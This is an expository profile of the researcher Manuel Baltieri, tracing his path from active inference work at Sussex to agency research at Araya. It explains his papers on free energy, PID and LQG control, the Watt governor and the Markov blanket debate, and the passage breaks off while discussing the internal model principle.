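# Manuel Baltieri's career: from active inference at Sussex to agency research at Araya in Tokyo

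## Education and research posts, from Trento to Tokyo

Manuel Baltieri is a researcher at Araya Inc., a Tokyo company working on neuroscience and artificial intelligence. He studies mathematically what makes something an agent. On his profile at Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable and research projects, he informally defines agents as autonomous systems that act on their environment to fulfil their goals. His working hypothesis is that a system is an agent only if it models relevant parts of its environment while interacting with it. This assumes that agent and environment are separate, so he also asks how one system comes to divide into the two.

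His recent work concerns world models, which in AI are representations that predict how an agent and its environment will interact. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually ask which variables such a model predicts, but should first ask whether it describes the environment, the agent, or the two coupled together.

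He came to these questions from control theory and a theory of the brain. Even the titles of his dissertations are hard to understand without a few ideas from both.

### Control, inference and free energy

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. The heating warms the room, which changes the next measurement. This loop is feedback control. Engineers call the thermostat the controller, the room the plant and the weather outside the environment. The weather disturbs the room, but the thermostat cannot influence the weather.

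In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a controller's success using a chosen set of target states for the plant and environment together. The controller succeeds if the whole system, wherever it starts, eventually enters that set and stays there. Because the set covers the environment too, a thermostat's target room temperature, for example, may depend on the weather. The definition does not refer to knowledge or belief, and a metal strip that bends in the cold and closes a switch could meet it.

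Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Suppose one expects the room to be at 20 degrees, give or take two, and a thermometer with a typical error of one degree reads 17. Write $x$ for the true temperature and $y$ for the reading. The rule is

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, the result is an average weighted by reliability. The thermometer counts four times as much as the prior expectation, so the best estimate is 17.6 degrees. The numerator combines an expectation about the temperature with an account of how temperatures produce readings. This combination is a generative model, meaning a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce observations.

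The trouble is the bottom line. To get $p(y)$, the overall probability of the reading, one has to add up the contributions of every possible hidden state. That is easy for a single temperature and hopeless for most of what surrounds an animal. A standard way round it is to start with a guess $q(x)$ about the hidden state and adjust the guess so as to lower the quantity

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x,y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big) - \ln p(y).$$

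This is the variational free energy. The middle expression contains only the guess and the generative model, so one can use it without knowing $p(y)$. In the expression on the right, the first term measures how far the guess is from the correct Bayesian answer. This term is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so free energy never falls below $-\ln p(y)$, which measures how improbable the reading is under the model. Lowering the free energy moves the guess towards the correct answer.

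In the example, once the estimate has settled at 17.6 degrees, free energy is still 0.9 higher than it would be for a reading of exactly 20. Revising the estimate further would raise free energy, but turning on the heating removes the remaining 0.9 as the room warms and the reading rises to 20. The central idea of active inference is that perception reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations by changing the estimate, while action reduces it by changing what there is to sense.

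The figure of 20 degrees is now both an expectation and a target. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the general principle. Active inference encodes both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions, and choosing an action means inferring what one would most probably have done if the goals were met. This depends on the expectation staying fixed. If it drifted towards the thermometer's reading, the mismatch would vanish at 17 degrees and the heating would stay off.

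Active inference derives from the free energy principle, proposed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. The principle holds that living systems can be described as minimising variational free energy. Baltieri outlined his doctoral project in *Active Inference agents as a model of cognition*, where he introduced active inference more cautiously, as a possible unifying theory of perception and action in neuroscience and biology. According to this theory, the brain makes sense of the world by predicting its own sensory input.

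### Trento and Sussex

Baltieri received a bachelor's degree in information and business organisation engineering from the University of Trento, in northern Italy, in 2012. His dissertation, supervised by Roberto Battiti and Mauro Brunato, was on choosing investment portfolios under constraints. According to the CV on his website, he also worked on portfolios with both men from February to June 2012, as an intern at the Italian company Reactive Search. There he used multi-objective methods, which look for good compromises between conflicting aims.

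He changed subject with a master's in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at the University of Sussex, which he finished in 2014. Simon McGregor supervised his dissertation, "A free energy principle for path tracking in a 1D world". A one-dimensional world is about the simplest setting for the principle, and he kept using small models of this kind in later work.

From January to September 2015 he was a research assistant to Christopher Buckley at Sussex, building generative models for simulated agents that have bodies and behave less than optimally. That year McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley released a preprint, "A minimal active inference agent". Sussex then gave him a three-year doctoral scholarship, and Buckley and Thomas Nowotny supervised his doctorate.

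Baltieri received a PhD in informatics and artificial intelligence in 2019 for his thesis, "Active inference: building a new bridge between control theory and embodied cognitive science". His examiners were Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, and Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire who applies information theory to agents. Baltieri's project outline had drawn on Clark's argument that brains may use simple, action-oriented models rather than the detailed ones others had supposed.

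As a doctoral student, Baltieri was a teaching assistant on courses ranging from computer vision to artificial life. In 2017 and 2018 he also ran the seminars of the university's Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group and invited 20 to 30 outside speakers to them.

He stayed on at Sussex for most of 2019. From February to June he held a fixed-term lectureship in machine learning, teaching courses on neural networks and the fundamentals of the field. From March to October he was also a postdoctoral fellow with Buckley, the consciousness researcher Anil Seth and Warrick Roseboom. The fellowship involved running active inference on robots using Bayesian neural networks, which attach uncertainties to their parameters, and modelling how people handle uncertainty in perception experiments.

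### How Japan came in

Baltieri already had connections in Japan. In 2017 he attended a computational neuroscience course in Okinawa and a summer school in Osaka, both of which turned away most applicants. That December he went back for two months as a visiting graduate researcher at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo, on a scholarship of about $5,000 from the institute's origins-of-life network. His hosts were Olaf Witkowski and Nathaniel Virgo.

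His work there was on how life might have started. He modelled it with reacting and diffusing chemicals, swarms of simple particles, and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed local rules. He then used measures from information theory to analyse the self-organised patterns. On his website, under the heading *Vision*, he lists the questions behind the visit, including whether homeostasis, the ability to keep internal conditions steady, is enough to distinguish living things from non-living ones, and whether control theory is the right language for homeostasis. A thermostat keeps a condition steady and nobody thinks it is alive, so if control theory does capture homeostasis, something else must distinguish life.

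During those two months he also gave a talk on the free energy principle, action and perception at Takashi Ikegami's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, at a meeting in Kyoto involving the Honda Research Institute, and, in December 2017, at Taro Toyoizumi's Laboratory for Neural Computation and Adaptation at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute for the natural sciences. Baltieri joined Toyoizumi's laboratory less than two years later.

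The oLife programme in the Netherlands, which funds research on the origins of life, had also awarded Baltieri a three-year fellowship worth about $140,000. It would have continued the line of work he had begun at the Earth-Life Science Institute. He withdrew from it to accept a two-year fellowship worth about $80,000, for which the Royal Society in London selected the candidates and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) paid. This took him to brain theory and to Toyoizumi's group, which had a link to his supervisor, Buckley. Toyoizumi's page at the University of Tokyo lists a 2018 paper he wrote with Buckley on how an animal's own behaviour, through feedback from its surroundings, steadies the activity of its neurons, a feedback-control problem close to Baltieri's own interests.

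Baltieri worked in RIKEN's Laboratory for Neural Computation and Adaptation from November 2019 to October 2021. According to RIKEN's page on the laboratory, it uses computer models to study how brain circuits process information and adapt to their environment, with mathematics borrowed from statistical physics and information theory. In his CV, Baltieri describes his part of the work as Bayesian modelling of brains "in artificial and biological agents". He also simulated groups of moving particles to study when an observer perceives agency in them, and wrote software for one of the inference methods that active inference relies on. From September to November 2021, as his fellowship was ending, he consulted for the company Nested Minds Network, writing code for active inference models with uses in robotics, machine learning and finance.

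### Araya

In November 2021 he moved to Araya, a company that the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai founded in December 2013. Kanai has worked there full time since 2015. Before that, he was a Reader in cognitive neuroscience at Sussex, according to GESDA's *Ryota Kanai* (2025). Baltieri's previous employer also had a Sussex connection.

Araya has at most a hundred employees, according to its recent job advertisement *Researcher (NeuroAI/Consciousness)*. The job involves decoding brain signals with large AI models. The advertisement describes a research team that draws on neuroscience, mathematics, philosophy and AI to find the computational principles behind intelligence and consciousness. Public money supports some of this research. Kanai directed *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations*, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) project whose stated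 aim was to create artificial systems with conscious experience, intention and will. He has also managed a project on AI-assisted brain-machine interfaces under Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme, according to SCAI's *Ryota Kanai* (2023). A company with such projects has more room for basic theory than most AI firms of its size.

Baltieri spent his first eleven months at Araya working not on theory but on program synthesis (getting software to write programs), particularly on large language models. He describes the job as optimising architectures, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and measuring performance. It is the only period of his career after 2014 with no visible tie to agents or active inference.

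In October 2022 he became Chief Researcher, with a completely different assignment: to work on mathematical theories of how agents and environments interact. He used applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, and string diagrams, which show systems as boxes joined by wires. The theories were meant for modelling decision making and reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. That winter he taught a course on formal approaches to agency at Hokkaido University, and in March 2023 he gave the first of his talks to AI alignment researchers.

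He has continued to work on the same subject. His Manifund profile gives his title as Chief Researcher in Foundations of Agency, Life and Cognition, and the preprint of August 2026 lists Araya as his first affiliation. Virgo, one of the people from the 2017 visit, co-wrote the 2025 paper on the internal model principle with him.

### Artificial life, and the tie to Sussex

Alongside these jobs, Baltieri has been an organiser in artificial life, the field of both his Sussex master's and his Tokyo visit. The field took shape after a workshop that Chris Langton held in September 1987 (Dorin and Stepney, 2024, *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*). Langton defined it as the study of "life as it could be", in contrast to a biology confined to life on Earth. This broad scope suits Baltieri, who wants a definition of agents that does not depend on what they are made of.

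At ALIFE, the field's main conference, he created Hybrid Life, a series of special sessions on combining biological, artificial and cognitive systems. He was lead co-organiser of all five, from Tokyo in 2018 to the 2022 conference, which Trento hosted online. In 2023 he published a review article of the same name with Witkowski and three other colleagues, and served as local and proceedings chair when ALIFE was held in Sapporo.

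The International Society for Artificial Life then elected him to its board for a term from November 2023 to October 2027. He is its Community Development Chair, according to *Elected in the Board of Directors of ISAL* (2024), a notice on his website. The board manages the society, helps organise the conferences and deals with the field's journal. When ISAL (2025) called for nominations to the other seats, it named Baltieri and Witkowski among the six elected members with two years left to serve.

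Baltieri has also held a visiting fellowship in informatics at Sussex since 2019, at first supervising master's students and modelling perception experiments. The university now lists him as an Honorary Senior Research Fellow. His second affiliation on the August 2026 preprint, after Araya, is the Sussex informatics department.

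## The doctoral work at Sussex on active inference and control

Baltieri's doctorate tried to connect embodied cognitive science with Bayesian inference. Embodied cognitive science holds that thinking depends on the body and on constant exchange with the surroundings. Its supporters often call their views "4E", for enactive, embodied, extended and embedded. In his thesis, *Active inference* (2019), Baltieri took up four of their ideas: cognition extends beyond the brain, it needs no explicit representations of the world, agent and environment form one coupled system, and real-time feedback from the environment is necessary. He wrote that mathematical models linking these ideas to Bayesian inference were largely missing.

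Control theory had the mathematics, but the version neuroscientists had borrowed treated perception and action as separate processes. Active inference seemed to connect them, because both reduce a single quantity, free energy. In most existing active inference models, however, the agent had a detailed and accurate picture of its world, which is hard to believe of a simple animal such as an ant.

Buckley was Baltieri's co-author throughout this work. Baltieri's papers build on a mathematical review of the free energy principle that Buckley published in 2017 with McGregor, Seth and C. S. Kim.

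### The first models

*A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) simulates an organism on a ring of 16 cells. One cell releases a chemical whose concentration falls with distance. The organism's sensor reads only "high" or "low", and its motor attempts one step in either direction, succeeding three times in four. The task is to stay near a chosen cell. Another cell on the far side of the source has the same concentration, so the organism has to combine its readings with a record of its own moves.

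The researchers varied the number of rounds of adjustment the organism used to minimise free energy between moves, from 20 to 100. With fewer rounds, its estimates of its position were noticeably worse, but it spent its time in almost the same places, which showed that good control did not need accurate perception, at least on this easy task.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledged the framework's weaknesses. Their equations would describe any two coupled systems, and it is the theorist who attributes beliefs to one of them. All the organism's intelligence lies in its expectations, and active inference does little to explain where those come from. They also asked whether a theory with so much explanatory power could be falsified.

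The next model had even less knowledge built in. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, Baltieri and Buckley (2017) simulated a vehicle with two light sensors and two motors. Its generative model contains only the expectation that each motor's speed will match the light on the opposite side, with no lamp, position or preferred brightness. The vehicle still drives towards the light, like the simple machines Valentino Braitenberg described in the 1980s. Free energy reaches its minimum in under a tenth of a second, while the vehicle needs about two seconds to reach the lamp, so reaching the lamp is a side effect of meeting the expectation.

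The model weights each prediction error by its precision, which is the inverse of variance. A signal with a variance of 4, for example, has a precision of 0.25. When Baltieri and Buckley raised the precision of the motor readings and lowered that of the expected link between light and speed, the vehicle stopped moving. As in the heating example, the expectation had drifted to match the reading, so there was no error for action to correct.

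### Deriving a PID controller

The main result of the doctorate concerns PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. More than 90% of industrial controllers use all three terms or the first two, and biologists have also used PID control to explain how bacteria follow chemicals. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) argued in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* that anyone proposing active inference as a general theory of living systems should be able to say how it relates to PID control.

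Write $e$ for the error, the target minus the reading. The control signal is

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

A cruise control might have a target speed of 10 km/h. The proportional term applies more force the further the car falls below the target. Alone, it cannot hold the speed against a steady headwind, because its force drops to zero as the error does. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps applying force after the error has gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps oscillations. A constant called a gain sets the strength of each term, and choosing the three gains is the main difficulty.

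To get this from active inference, Baltieri and Buckley assumed bell-shaped noise, which reduces free energy to a sum of squared prediction errors weighted by their precisions. Let $y$ be the speed reading, $y'$ its rate of change and $y''$ the rate of change of that. Let $\mu$, $\mu'$ and $\mu''$ be the controller's estimates of the same three quantities, and $\eta$, $\eta'$ and $\eta''$ their target values. Apart from terms that contain only precisions,

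$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(y-\mu)^2+\pi'(y'-\mu')^2+\pi''(y''-\mu'')^2\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi_w(\mu'+\alpha(\mu-\eta))^2+\dots\big].$$

The first bracket grows when the estimates differ from the readings, and the second when they differ from the generative model, in which the speed, unlike a real car's, returns to its target by itself at a rate $\alpha$. The dots stand for two more terms of the same form. Baltieri and Buckley set $\alpha$ to 100,000 and kept the precision of the readings low, so the second bracket dominates and the estimate settles at the target almost regardless of the speedometer. This is the fixed expectation required in the heating example.

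Action has to remove the remaining error. It changes in whichever direction lowers free energy, so $da/dt = -\partial F/\partial a$. Since action affects only the readings, only the first bracket matters:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big[\pi(y-\mu)\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}+\pi'(y'-\mu')\frac{\partial y'}{\partial a}+\pi''(y''-\mu'')\frac{\partial y''}{\partial a}\Big].$$

The three derivatives state how the controller's action affects each reading. Baltieri and Buckley set them all to 1, as if opening the throttle raised speed, acceleration and the change in acceleration equally. They acknowledged that this looks inconsistent, and replied that a crude mapping is enough for control that is good but not optimal. Putting the targets in place of the estimates then gives

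$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx \pi(\eta-y)+\pi'(\eta'-y')+\pi''(\eta''-y'').$$

This is the rate at which the action changes. To find the action itself, one adds the changes up over time. If $y'$ and $y''$ really are the successive rates of change of $y$, then, apart from a constant starting value,

$$a(t)\approx \pi\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+\pi'\,e(t)+\pi''\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

This is the PID formula, with the precisions as gains, so $k_i=\pi$, $k_p=\pi'$ and $k_d=\pi''$. The error in the speed produces the integral term, the error in its first derivative produces the proportional term, and the error in its second derivative produces the derivative term.

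Suppose the speedometer reads 8 km/h. The speed is rising by 1 km/h per second, and that rise is itself shrinking by 1 km/h per second every second. The target is a steady 10 km/h, so both target rates are zero. With precisions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.5(10-8)+0.2(0-1)+0.1(0+1) = 1.0-0.2+0.1 = 0.9.$$

Over a tenth of a second, the action increases by 0.09. Doubling the assumed variance of the speedometer reading from 2 to 4 would reduce the first precision to 0.25 and the rate to 0.4, so the controller would correct more gently.

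Baltieri and Buckley tested the idea on a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h, using only the proportional and integral terms. After 150 seconds, a sudden force, such as wind, acted on the car. The generative model did not include wind, but the car soon returned to its target speed. Engineers would expect this of any controller with an integral term, so the simulation supports the derivation but does not show a new ability.

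### Perception and action without a motor copy

Neuroscientists who model movement often start from a different controller, known as linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It has two parts. An estimator, the Kalman–Bucy filter, works out the hidden state of the system from noisy readings, and a regulator chooses an action using that estimate. If the target is zero, the equations are

$$\frac{d\hat{x}}{dt} = A\hat{x}+Ba+K(y-C\hat{x}),\qquad a=-L\hat{x}.$$

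$\hat{x}$ is the estimate. The matrix $A$ describes how the system changes by itself, $B$ how actions change it, and $C$ how its state produces readings. $K$ and $L$ are the gains of the two parts. The term $Ba$ requires the regulator to send the estimator a copy of every command, so that the estimator can allow for movements the system caused. Neuroscientists call such a copy an efference copy.

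According to the separation principle, an engineer can design the estimator and the controller independently and the combination will still be optimal. The principle requires linear dynamics, Gaussian noise with known variances, a quadratic cost function, and knowledge of every input that affects the system, including the controller's own commands.

In *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, Baltieri and Buckley (2018) treated this principle as a precise version of an old idea about the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed that perceptual and motor systems are modules with little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Susan Hurley had called the resulting picture the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling between perception and action. Supporters of 4E views reject this picture and often appeal to feedback from the environment. Baltieri and Buckley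 replied that feedback is not enough to refute it, because an LQG controller has constant feedback and still keeps its two parts separate.

They argued that removing the motor copy does break the separation. In their view, a brain might satisfy the other four conditions approximately, but a copy is either there or not. This is open to challenge, since a nervous system could send a copy that is late, noisy or incomplete. They accepted that signals travel from motor to sensory areas, but cited recent disputes about what information those signals carry.

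In their version of active inference, the generative model does not include the agent's own commands. It predicts what the body should sense, and simple reflexes act to make the prediction true. The agent treats an outside push and its own movement the same way.

They compared the two designs in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019). The task was to bring a sliding block to rest at a target point on a frictionless surface. The LQG controller estimated the block's position and velocity well and stopped it at the target. When an outside force missing from the controller's model acted on the block, its estimates went wrong and the block drifted away. The active inference controller used a model in which an imaginary spring pulls the block to the target and an imaginary damper slows it. It brought the block to the target with or without the outside force,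 although its estimates were very inaccurate in both cases.

The comparison is less favourable to active inference than it looks, because the LQG controller lacked integral control, to which Baltieri and Buckley themselves attributed the robustness. Baltieri and Buckley (2020) noted in *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* that an engineer can also deal with a constant unknown force by adding it to the estimator as a hidden variable. The simulation therefore shows the value of compensating for unknown forces, and active inference is one way to do that.

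Giving up the copy also has drawbacks. The agent acts only because its estimate differs from what it senses, so the estimate is inaccurate while the agent pursues a goal. The agent also loses LQG's guarantee of optimality. Active inference does not compute the gains $K$ and $L$, and Baltieri and Buckley found that in practice researchers replaced them with approximations such as hand-set learning rates.

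Active inference can also include the commands in its model. *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (2019), a separate comparison with LQG control, includes the control input in the generative model, and the resulting controller multiplies a state estimate by a gain, much as LQG does. The idea that brains work without a copy of the commands is a hypothesis that Friston and others had added to the mathematics.

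By 2020, when Baltieri was at RIKEN, he and Buckley were also questioning other researchers' repeated claim that active inference's method of minimising free energy generalises Kalman filters. In one published comparison, active inference did better than a Kalman filter when the noise at one moment depended on the noise before it. But only the active inference method had the extra variables needed to represent such noise, and Baltieri and Buckley argued that a Kalman filter with the same addition could match it. Later, at Araya, Baltieri returned to agents without a motor copy as a co-author of *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025).

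### Whether the rewriting explains anything

In November 2018 Baltieri gave a talk in Delft called "PID control as active inference: what can we gain from this formulation?", according to the *List of presentations* on his website. The question is fair, because the linear model, the very large $\alpha$ and the derivatives set to 1 were all chosen to produce a PID controller, and once the gains are fixed the car behaves as it would under an ordinary one. The same question applies to the light-seeking vehicle, since Braitenberg needed only two crossed wires. Baltieri and Buckley admitted that their version was "rather complicated", though early results suggested that it handled heavy noise better.

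Their main answer for PID control was that the gains now mean something, and the meaning suggests how to set them. Existing tuning rules tend to serve one goal each and give quite different results. If a gain is a precision, the controller can treat it as one more unknown and adjust it to lower free energy. Baltieri and Buckley wrote the precision as $\pi=e^{\gamma}$, which keeps it positive, and let $\gamma$ change under the influence of

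$$-\frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-\pi(y-\mu)^2\big],$$

with some damping to prevent oscillation. The gain rises while the squared error is smaller than the assumed variance and falls while it is larger. It levels off when the precision matches the inverse of the average squared error.

They tried this on 20 simulated cars with randomly chosen starting gains. Each car ran once with fixed gains and once with gains tuned from 30 seconds until a disturbance arrived at 150 seconds. They measured the error accumulated until the speed came back to within 0.5 km/h of the target. Tuning clearly reduced this error and brought it to about the same value for all the cars. But the tuned controller was more sensitive to measurement noise, and speed and acceleration fluctuated more. Because the comparison was only with random gains, it does not show that the new method is better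 than the tuning rules engineers already use.

The other practical gain, which is easier to accept, is that a designer can tune two responses separately. A designer may want a car to resist wind quickly but move smoothly to a new target speed, and with an ordinary PID controller it is hard to adjust one response without changing the other. In the active inference version, the precisions of the readings govern the first response and those of the generative model govern the second. When Baltieri and Buckley varied only the generative model's precisions, the response to a disturbance stayed the same, while the change from 13 to 10 km/h became faster or slower. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review that Buckley co-wrote, adds that the equivalence makes PID control's hidden assumptions explicit, so an engineer who knows more about the system can build that knowledge in.

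Baltieri and Buckley also pointed out that any standard of good control can be rewritten as a prior expectation, so designers could add further requirements in the same way. This generality is useful for engineering, but it again raises the worry about falsifiability from 2015. If almost any controller can be reproduced by some set of expectations, finding a set that reproduces PID control is weak evidence that a bacterium using PID control is performing inference.

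## Whether models and boundaries belong to a system or to its observer

If one can reproduce almost any controller by choosing the right set of expectations, those expectations may belong to the person describing the controller rather than to the controller. Baltieri worked on this problem at RIKEN and then at Araya, and first studied it in a machine that nobody thinks has a mind.

### The Watt governor

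The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example for people who think cognition can work without internal representations. The arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and nothing in the governor compares a measured speed with a stored number to compute a correction.

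In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg nevertheless wrote down a generative model of the engine for the governor and derived the governor's behaviour as the reduction of prediction errors. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Let $y$ be the amount by which the engine exceeds its intended speed, and $\mu$ the amount by which the arms exceed their angle at that speed. Near the intended speed, and with plenty of friction, the spinning pushes the arms out in proportion to $y$ and gravity pulls them back in proportion to $\mu$:

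$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = b\,y - c\,\mu.$$

The constants $b$ and $c$ depend on weights, lengths and friction, and $b$ also depends on the units for the angle. In units that make $b$ smaller than $c$, consider the free energy

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c-b)\,\mu^2.$$

An estimate that changes to lower $F$ follows $-\partial F/\partial\mu = b(y-\mu)-(c-b)\mu = by-c\mu$. This is also the equation for the arms, so they move exactly as an estimate of the engine's speed would. Here $b$ is the precision of the speed reading, and $c-b$ is the precision of an expectation that the engine is running as intended. If $b$ is 2, $c$ is 3 and the engine is 6 revolutions per minute too fast, the arms settle at 4. This is the average of 6 and 0 with the reading counted twice, the same rule that combined the thermometer with the prior expectation. The valve corresponds to action, because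 slowing the engine lowers $F$ further.

The description depends on how numbers are assigned to angles, which has nothing to do with the engine. Halving the number assigned to every angle changes $b$ to 1 and leaves $c$ at 3. The reading now has a precision of 1 and the expectation a precision of 2, so the governor seems to give less weight to its sensory reading, although it hasn't physically changed.

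Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg concluded that the generative model is an implicit description for an observer, not a representation inside the governor. They also concluded that if virtually any system fits such a description, fitting a brain to it explains little about cognition. They still valued active inference as a mathematical tool for building models.

Success in describing a brain as an inference machine is therefore poor evidence that it has a model. Brains may still have models, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as recordings of neural activity.

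### Two kinds of Markov blanket

The governor paper was about models. Supporters of the free energy principle also had a proposal about boundaries, based on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side statistically independent of those on the other. Baltieri and three philosophers, Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga and Joe Dewhurst, criticised this proposal in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Bruineberg led the work, as Baltieri (2021) noted in a website post of the same title. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries and a response.

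Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain the original idea of a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. Movement in the house or a power surge can set it off. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears it, but because he has tinnitus, he sometimes phones when it is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, because once someone knows the state of both, learning whether a burglar or a cat was in the house does not help them predict the call.

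More generally, a variable's blanket contains whatever directly influences it, whatever it directly influences, and anything else that directly influences those effects. The movement's blanket includes the power surge because both can set off the alarm. Movement and surges occur independently, but once the alarm has gone off, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets in 1988. They save work because anyone estimating a variable can ignore everything outside its blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket in this sense a "Pearl blanket". It is part of a model, as a contour line is part of a map. They use "Friston blanket", a name they credit to Martin Biehl, for a blanket that is supposed to be a real boundary, like a river in the landscape.

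They trace the change to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a fluid and affected their neighbours through Newtonian and electrochemical forces, although a third of them could not affect others electrochemically. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston tabulated which ones influenced which. He designated the eight most densely connected as "internal", used the table to find their blanket, and called everything else "external". On a plot, the blanket surrounded the internal particles like a cell membrane.

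Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the forces act only at short range and the particles are close together. They also point out that Friston chose the number eight and chose to count electrochemical influences but not Newtonian ones in his table. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different table.

### Why a statistical blanket is not a boundary

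Bruineberg and colleagues' main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer tapping below the kneecap can make the spinal neurons fire and the leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's own brain. Because both influence the same neurons, the rule that put the power surge in the movement's blanket also puts the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command, so if blankets are the boundaries of agents, the hammer is part of the patient's boundary.

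Counting the spinal neurons as internal too would bring the movement of the leg into the blanket, along with anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from another person. Leaving out these other influences would give more sensible boundaries, but the result would no longer be a Markov blanket.

The blanket also depends on how much detail the model contains. In a finer model, the hammer acts on a tendon, the tendon stretches a muscle, and the muscle sends the signal, so the hammer is no longer directly connected to the neurons. Scientists usually choose between models by weighing accuracy against simplicity, given their data and their question. To use a blanket as an agent's boundary, one would first have to justify one model over the others, and once that is done the blanket adds little.

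Some defenders of the principle had proposed counting only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy. But if a governor minimises free energy, this condition does not limit the count to minds or living things. Other researchers had already described the Earth's climate as minimising free energy.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two ideas and object only to the second. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to perform inference, and researchers can test versions of this idea against brain recordings and eye movements. In "inference within a model", the organism and its boundary are themselves parts of a network of probabilities. Its defenders need a separate argument that the world has such a structure, and Bruineberg and colleagues found none in the literature.

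### Friston's reply and the answer to it

Friston replied that the two blankets are the same mathematical object, which Pearl applied to a fixed network and he applies to systems that change over time. He confirmed that he uses blankets to model the real boundaries of living systems. He also accepted that no single blanket is privileged, but denied that this makes the choice arbitrary, because nature has many real divisions at different scales. This last point is the hardest to answer, because if the theory predicts many blankets, finding several in the knee-jerk example does not refute it.

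Bruineberg and colleagues used Friston's own papers to answer the claim that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same. In a system whose next state depends only on its present one, the present separates the past from the future, so it is a Pearl blanket. Friston had written in 2021 that it is not a blanket in his sense. He had also restricted the principle to systems in which certain parts do not directly affect others. A Friston blanket thus involves statistical independence plus several assumptions about how the system behaves, and the success of Pearl's tool does not support those assumptions.

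On arbitrariness, they replied that the modeller must specify which states are internal before the method can find a blanket, so the method cannot discover where an agent is. This argument is convincing about discovery, but it leaves open whether a blanket around something chosen for good reasons, such as a cell, might correspond to a real feature of that thing.

A commentary by Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Biehl added a technical difficulty. Friston defined his blankets for systems that have settled into a statistically steady state. If the inside of such a system is independent of the outside given the blanket's present state, it cannot hold more information about the outside than the blanket does at that moment. An animal that remembered where it had buried food would therefore not have a Friston blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues noted that many active inference models use past information,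 and that these models work without Friston blankets.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Baltieri's former Sussex colleagues Seth, Korbak and Tschantz were more conciliatory. They welcomed the distinction but argued for a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Bruineberg and colleagues liked the idea of a continuum but rejected placing Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other. A scientist can use a Pearl blanket to look for real features of the world and treat a Friston blanket as a convenient fiction.

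The philosopher Wanja Wiese thought the debate had concentrated on the wrong part of the theory. Most theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its surroundings without deriving it. In his view, the free energy principle's contribution is a way to read a system's internal states as probabilities about external ones. Baltieri's next major paper on the subject is about when such a reading is legitimate, though it starts from control theory rather than Friston's principle.

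### What it takes for one system to model another

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. A family of results in control theory, known as the internal model principle, makes related claims precise. In 2025 Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo and the mathematician Matteo Capucci asked what "model" means in these results, and whether it has anything to do with Bayesian beliefs.

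Baltieri and colleagues describe a system by its states and a rule for updating them. For systems without inputs, a model is a map $\mu$ from the states of a system $X$ to the states of another system $M$, usually a simpler one. Every state of $M$ has to correspond to at least one state of $X$, which mathematicians express by calling the map surjective. The map also has to respect the dynamics:

$$\mu\big(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)\big) = \mathrm{upd}_M\big(\mu(x)\big).$$

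Updating the original system and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then updating the model. If the systems have inputs, the map must translate those too.

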